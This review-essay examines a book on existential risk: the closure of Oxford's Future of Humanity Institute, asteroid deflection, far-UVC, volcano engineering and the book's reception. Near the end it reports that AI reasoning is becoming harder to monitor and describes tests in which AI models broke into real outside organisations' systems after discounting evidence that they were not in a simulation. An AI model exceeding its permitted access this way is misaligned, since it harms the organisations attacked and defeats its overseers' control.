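Ough tried to reach the faculty and the university administration, but the chapter has no named source from either. Its only sources from elsewhere in Oxford are two anonymous academics. One, a don in another department, had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. The other has links to the faculty but sympathises with the institute.

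FHI's alumni disagree with each other, which helps the book's explanation. Cotton-Barratt, Cremer and Ó hÉigeartaigh all criticise the institute from experience. But they can only describe the faculty's behaviour and guess at its motives. Ough could have asked staff at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another Oxford research group under the same faculty, how many emails their grants took, but he does not report doing so.

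### The magazine version and the book

Ough's article in Asterisk tells the same story in many of the same sentences. The differences that bear on the closure are these:

| Subject | Asterisk, November 2024 | Chapter 8, proofs of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FHI's minor offences | Gmail, missing risk assessments, a SIM card | Gmail, missing risk assessments |
| Bostrom's regret | He wishes he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020 | Absent |
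| The lost COVID grant | Had "real consequences" | Cost "present-day lives", in the staff's view |
| Criticism of Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt's letter | The letter and Cremer's charge of autocracy |
| The faculty's motives | A possible grudge | A possible grudge, or jealousy |
| The list of threats from 2019 | Absent | In a footnote |
| The slur in the 1996 email | Redacted | Printed |

The SIM card was for a visitor, and FHI forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. The story is trivial, but the book is worse without it, because no other story in either version shows what FHI's carelessness was like for the people who had to deal with it.

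Bostrom's regret is a bigger loss. He told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were throwing "sand into the gears". If FHI's director thinks he should have closed it then, the later scandals explain less of the closure.

On balance, the book is slightly harder on the university than the earlier version. Besides the claim about lives, it adds a quotation from the academic with links to the faculty, who compares FHI to an SAS team "killed by paperwork". Cremer's criticism has the opposite effect, but it concerns Bostrom personally. The general charge that FHI was partly to blame appears in both versions, but Ough makes it less prominent in the book.

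### Errors in the proofs

Most of the mistakes in the proofs are small, and HarperCollins may have corrected them before printing. Ough writes that Torres found the 1996 email "seventeen years later", but the gap is about 26 years, the figure Bostrom used in his apology. The magazine version has no number there, so the error is new to the book. Both versions place the FTX collapse in October 2022, but the exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

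The chapter also says that Sandberg posted the apology to Twitter on 9 January 2023. That is the date on the document, but according to a forum post from the time, *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, Sandberg linked to it on 11 January. Two of the endnotes are also wrong. The notes for a doctoral thesis on transhumanism and for the paperclip quotation both lead to Bostrom's paper on whether we live in a simulation. Ough did correct the date of that paper, which the magazine had given as 2001 instead of 2003.

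Ough's claim that FHI "had become larger than the body that housed it" is doubtful. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, and Oxford's philosophy faculty is one of the largest in the world. He may mean research staff or income. If he means people, the claim is almost certainly wrong, and it makes the faculty look more overwhelmed than it was.

Ough's passage on the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is also out of date. He presents GPI as proof that an unusual institute could survive the faculty's bureaucracy, describing it as "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible". According to GPI, it closed at the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the hardback came out. GPI's short history of itself gives no reason for the closure. By academic standards, GPI had a solid record over its seven years. Its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals, held 20 academic workshops and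 sent young economists on to leading universities. Ough's comparison still suggests that conventional work made it easier to operate within the faculty, but it can no longer show that such work was enough to keep an institute open.

### What came afterwards

Bostrom told The Guardian that he had resigned from Oxford after the closure (*Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*). He told Ough that the closure had been a relief and that he had had enough of academia. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new independent institute in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI, and Eric Drexler continued to work on AI governance and strategy.

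Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, comes closest to reuniting the institute's former staff. It is based in Oxford but independent of the university. Ough says that by 2025 it had brought together Ord, the former research scholar Fin Moorhouse, and Will MacAskill, who co-founded effective altruism with Ord. In the magazine version, Ough placed Ord at the Oxford Martin School, which is part of the university. Ord may have moved or held both positions.

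Meanwhile, Oxford opened a Human-Centered AI Lab. Ough says the university announced it within four months of closing FHI, but the gap was probably closer to four and a half months, since the earliest press report on the lab's site is dated 4 September 2024. He assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI. He points to its promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI and jokes that the differences are new staff and more deference to classical philosophy.

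The resemblance is mostly in the wording. University of Oxford's *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab* describes a group that will turn philosophical ideas such as autonomy and decentralisation into open-source software, and it does not mention existential risk. Still, the lab shows that the philosophy faculty did not object in principle to AI research or to private money, since the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, supports the lab and endowed its director's professorship. But the faculty was not taking on another Bostrom, because the director, Philipp Koralus, was already one of its own philosophers, as Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reported.

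## The efforts against other dangers, and what reviewers made of the book

FHI mostly produced ideas, but several people in Ough's other chapters work on physical defences, which are at very different stages. NASA has moved an asteroid. Companies sell far-UVC lamps, which kill airborne germs, though there is much less evidence that they prevent infections. The foods that David Denkenberger would rely on if sunlight were lost exist, but in amounts far too small to feed the world. Nobody has tried to stop a supervolcano from erupting.

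### Moving an asteroid

In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 177 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The mission, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), tested the simplest form of planetary defence, which is to hit an asteroid with a spacecraft years before it is due to reach Earth. Even a slight change in the asteroid's speed can then make it cross Earth's path too early or too late to collide. The spacecraft weighed 570 kilograms and was travelling at about 22,530 kilometres an hour, according to Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun*.

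NASA chose a pair of asteroids because the change in orbit would be easy to measure. Dimorphos took about 12 hours to circle Didymos before the impact, and DART shortened that by 33 minutes. Physics World's *Debris ejected from the DART impact helped give asteroid Dimorphos an extra push* explains that much of the push came from rubble that flew out of the crater. The rubble shot backwards and drove the asteroid forwards, as exhaust drives a rocket.

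Some of the rubble escaped the pair, which slightly altered the path of both asteroids around the Sun. In 2026, Makadia, Chesley and colleagues reported in *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* that this was the first measured change humans had made to a celestial body's orbit around the Sun. The pair's 770-day orbit changed by about 0.15 seconds, according to SciTechDaily. That amounts to a few kilometres per orbit, so it would take thousands of years to shift the pair by the radius of the Earth. A real defence mission would deflect a single small asteroid more, because the push would not also have to move a much heavier companion.

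DART is good evidence that people could deflect an asteroid big enough to destroy a city, given enough warning. It is weaker evidence that they could deflect one as big as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has about 180,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and one spacecraft like DART would hardly change its course.

### Far-UVC light

In Chapter 9, Ough imagines an engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory and causes a pandemic worse than Covid-19. One of the defences he describes is far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. In an early blurb, the publisher said the book would feature a physicist who had invented a germ-killing lightbulb. This physicist is probably the chapter's source on far-UVC.

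Hospitals have used ultraviolet lamps against germs for decades, but the usual wavelength, 254 nanometres, can injure skin and eyes, so the lamps have to point away from people. Proteins absorb far-UVC much more strongly than they absorb that wavelength, so most of it stops in the dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye. Bacteria and viruses are small enough for the light to pass through them, damaging their proteins and genetic material. In principle, a far-UVC lamp can therefore stay on in a crowded room. The lamp also works before anyone has identified the pathogen, which would matter a lot in the first weeks of an engineered pandemic, when there would be no vaccine.

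Far-UVC lamps have done well in laboratory tests. In 2022 a British-led team reported that it had released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber, where the lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by more than 90%. It is much harder to find out whether the lamps reduce infections among people in a building, partly because those people also meet elsewhere. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms still need ventilation. Far-UVC is close to being usable on a large scale, but a government that bought millions of lamps today would be relying mainly on evidence that they kill germs, rather than evidence that they prevent infections.

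### Food without sunlight

An asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war could each put enough dust, sulphur or soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests for years. The world's stored food would last months. Denkenberger, an engineer, studies what people could eat once it ran out.

His answer is to make food with sources of energy that do not depend on this year's sunshine. Fungi grow on dead trees, factories can turn wood into sugar, and some bacteria make protein while living on natural gas or hydrogen. Seaweed and hardy crops could use whatever sunlight was left. The fungi interested Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for The Spectator. But fresh mushrooms have only about 25 calories per 100 grams, so a person who ate nothing else would need around 8 kilograms a day, and the other foods would have to provide most of the energy.

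All of these foods can be made now, and people already eat several of them, but it would be difficult to make enough. Eight billion people eating 2,100 calories a day would need about 4 million tonnes of dry food daily. A factory making 20,000 tonnes of bacterial protein a year, which is large for that industry, could meet the energy needs of about 100,000 people. Governments would have to convert other factories within months, during a disaster, and countries that still had food might refuse to export it. Denkenberger's plans are most useful if somebody prepares beforehand, for instance by designing the conversions and testing one at full size. Such research is cheap compared with a space mission, and it would help against several dangers.

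### Cooling a supervolcano

Most victims of a super-eruption die of cold and hunger, because sulphur particles in the upper atmosphere reflect sunlight. About ten years ago, researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory suggested preventing super-eruptions by drawing heat out of volcanoes as geothermal energy, which would take thousands of years. In his essay on re-engineering the climate, Ough (2025) quotes an employee of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory who calls the engineering challenge "just beyond description". Ough considers the idea "fanciful" for now.

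Sandberg, the chapter's main interviewee, is more cautious than its title, *Stoppering a Supervolcano*, suggests. In *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering*, Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani (2023) argue for research into such methods but say the risks are too great to justify using them in the near future. One of the two broad approaches they describe is to drill into or near a magma reservoir before an eruption to cool it or let out gas. The other is to release substances from aircraft into the upper atmosphere after an eruption, to make the sulphur particles clump together and fall sooner.

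The US Geological Survey says that drilling to relieve the pressure on magma ready to erupt would make an eruption more likely, and that minerals would quickly seal any hole near the magma anyway. Cassidy and colleagues reply that geothermal drillers have hit magma by accident five times, in Iceland, Hawaii and Kenya, without causing an eruption. In Hawaii in 2005 the magma rose 8 metres up the well and stopped. But five accidents are a small sample, and the researchers concede that they are probably unrepresentative. A reservoir already close to erupting might react differently, and modelling suggests that cooling one quickly could itself trigger an eruption by forcing gas out of the magma.

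The best precedents are smaller projects. After gas from Lake Nyos in Cameroon suffocated 1,700 people in 1986, engineers tested a siphon with a garden hose, then gradually installed larger pipes. By 2018 they had fully degassed both Nyos and a second dangerous lake. At Mount Kelud in Indonesia, engineers drained most of a crater lake through tunnels in the 1920s, and the mudflows from the next eruption were smaller. But that eruption blocked the tunnels, the lake refilled, and mudflows in 1966 killed 300 people. A scheme that has to run for thousands of years would need far better maintenance than Kelud's tunnels got.

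The next step is the Krafla Magma Testbed in Iceland, where scientists plan to drill on purpose into a 900°C magma chamber about 2 kilometres down. Drilling will start in 2027 at the earliest, according to *Deep Dive* (2026), an article from LMU, the Munich university whose volcanologist Yan Lavallée leads the project's science committee. The researchers want to place sensors in the magma and learn how to forecast eruptions and extract energy. They will also pump water in and out and record how the magma reacts. Although they are not trying to prevent an eruption, this is the sort of evidence Sandberg's side of the argument lacks. Only about 30% of active volcanoes have any monitoring, a figure that Poole (2025) mentions with some alarm in *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*. Monitoring the others would be a much better use of money than trying to cool Yellowstone.

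### Climate, energy and arms control

The climate chapter covers people who want to cool the planet by imitating the effect of a volcanic eruption on a smaller scale. Make Sunsets, a start-up, sends up balloons that burst in the upper atmosphere and release sulphur dioxide, which reflects a little sunlight. One of its two founders told Ough, "We should not be the ones doing this!" In his essay, Ough compares the founders to characters from *Breaking Bad*. He lists the objections to the method, including acid rain, changes in the weather and the lack of anyone's consent, but he expects some government to try it seriously within a few years.

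Chapter 7, on geothermal energy, describes the Kola Superdeep Borehole, which the Soviets drilled 12 kilometres into the Earth, and Quaise, a company that wants to go deeper by using beams of energy to melt or vaporise rock. Drilling for very hot fluids near volcanoes may also strike magma again, so the energy industry could do some of the supervolcano research without intending to.

The nuclear chapter shows that a defence can also be lost. Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026, after the book's hardback was published but before the paperback.

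### The AI chapters

Chapter 11 follows research on AI alignment from FHI's early influence to current methods. Ough interviews Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model arrives at its answers by studying its internal calculations. He then turns to Buck Shlegeris, who left that field to work on AI control.

Chapter 12, *Poking the Shoggoth*, is named after a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which AI researchers use as a joke about the strange system behind a chatbot's polite manner. The chapter describes how Rishi Sunak's government set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its job has become harder since. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without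 showing their reasoning. Testers therefore have less written reasoning to read when they try to find out what a model is doing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the main figure in chapter 13, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. He then founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is only a forecast, and from people who have been worried for years, but Kokotajlo is a more important interviewee now than when the book came out.

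### The reviews

The fullest professional review is Poole's, in The Spectator of 16 August 2025. He thought Ough wrote with "vim and colour" about many interesting subjects, and his favourite chapter was the one on deep drilling. He enjoyed Ough's comparison of the Earth to a coconut shy but found some of the other jokes laboured. His main complaint was that too many chapters were about AI. The fear that AI will kill everyone, he wrote, is probably "just another millennarian apocalypse cult", and nobody in the book seemed to mind the harm AI already does, such as inventing court cases and exploiting artists' work.

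Poole is right that present harms deserve attention. Ough worries about some of them, such as recommender algorithms, but the evidence for that comes from his forum session rather than the book. Poole's suspicion that the government renamed the AI institute to please Anthropic, an American AI company, is much weaker, since his only evidence is that the government announced a partnership with the company at the same time. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks to security.

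He called current AI systems "giant plagiarism machines" that recombine what they have copied, a description that has aged badly. Fifteen months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, which had no existing proof to copy. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported the result.

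Poole also wrote that fears about superintelligence rest on science-fictional argument and impressions of the latest chatbot. This was unfair to some of the researchers Ough interviewed, who run experiments, and real incidents have happened since. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Some of the people Poole calls a cult may well behave like one, but that has no bearing on whether they are right. They had warned about AI doing damage that nobody had asked for, and these incidents are an example, though they are a long way from extinction and the testers' own mistake had connected the models to the internet.

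Other professional reviews are hard to find. The publisher's page quotes The Times as calling the book "Consummate and thorough", but the full review does not seem to be freely available, and three words are too few to show what the reviewer thought. The same page quotes "Darkly entertaining" from The Spectator, whereas Poole wrote "entertainingly dark". In Tremlett and Ough's forum session, Ough quoted a reviewer who said that geothermal energy lay "beyond my natural curiosities". He named neither the reviewer nor the publication. The reviewer was not Poole, whose review came out ten days after the session and who liked the geothermal chapter best.

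Ordinary readers were fairly positive, with 25 people on Goodreads giving Ough's book an average of about 3.5 out of 5 by March 2026. The most positive of the eight written reviews, by a reader who disclosed that Ough is a friend, praised the book's lightness and curiosity. Another reader preferred Gottemoeller's slow negotiations to the more glamorous schemes. Several readers grew tired of the book in the middle, and one had read enough about apocalypse after eight chapters.

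The most useful criticism on Goodreads came from a reader who stopped reading closely at the FHI chapter. They wanted more about the institute's work and less about its internal politics, and asked how seriously to take big thinkers who failed to hire a competent office manager. The joke is a little unfair, since bad administration does not make a philosophical argument wrong. But FHI's staff listed the threats to their institute in 2019 and still could not save it, so it is reasonable to ask how well they would have advised a government. The reader also complained that Ough presents technology as the answer to most problems and neglects regulation, and that his chapter on ageing ignores how much malaria control and basic health care could lengthen lives in poor countries. These complaints seem fair based on Ough's own summary, which is mostly about inventors, scientists and officials from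 rich countries.

A harsher reader accused Ough of supporting solar geoengineering because he had been charmed by the people doing it. Ough's essay is more guarded. It shows some affection for the founders of Make Sunsets, but Ough also says that people should not lightly break the taboo against acting without democratic consent.

### Are rare disasters a reason for calm?

The Spectator Australia printed a longer ending to Poole's review, including an objection missing from the British magazine's site. According to Poole, Ough thinks we are fairly safe from huge natural disasters at present because they have happened only once every 10,000 or 100 million years. Poole calls this irrational because such events need not follow a regular pattern and one "could easily happen tomorrow".

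Low concern does not depend on a regular pattern. Suppose that a disaster happens once in T years on average and is equally likely at any moment, however long it has been since the last one. The chance of at least one in the next t years is then:

1 − e^(−t/T)

A disaster that happens on average once in 10,000 years has about a 1% chance of happening in the next century. Regular spacing could be more frightening, because if the disaster came exactly every 10,000 years and the last one was 9,950 years ago, the next would be certain to come within the century.

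| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption like Tambora's in 1815 | About 625 years | 15% |
| Poole's more frequent example | 10,000 years | 1% |
| Severe super-eruption, by Ough's estimate | 50,000 to 100,000 years | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Poole's rarer example | 100 million years | 0.0001% |

Poole is right that the disaster could come tomorrow, but wrong to say it could "easily" do so. If an event happens on average once in 10,000 years, the chance of it happening on any given day is about one in 3.7 million. These averages are uncertain, especially for eruptions, because the geological record is incomplete. But even if an average were wrong by a factor of three, most people alive today would never see the event.

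Even a small chance of disaster can justify spending money. If a disaster with a 1% chance per century would kill a billion people, the average loss is 100,000 lives a year. Ough goes slightly too far in his essay when he calls an imminent super-eruption fanciful, and the table suggests that he should worry more about eruptions the size of Tambora's. An eruption that size has roughly a one-in-seven chance of happening this century and could damage harvests around the world.

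The same arithmetic is awkward for Poole, who thinks asteroids and other catastrophes are much more dangerous than AI. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth once in 100 million years, the chance per century is one in a million. To rank AI below that, he would have to be confident that its chance of destroying humanity this century is even smaller. But he also says that nobody knows how to calculate that chance, so he cannot know that it is so low.
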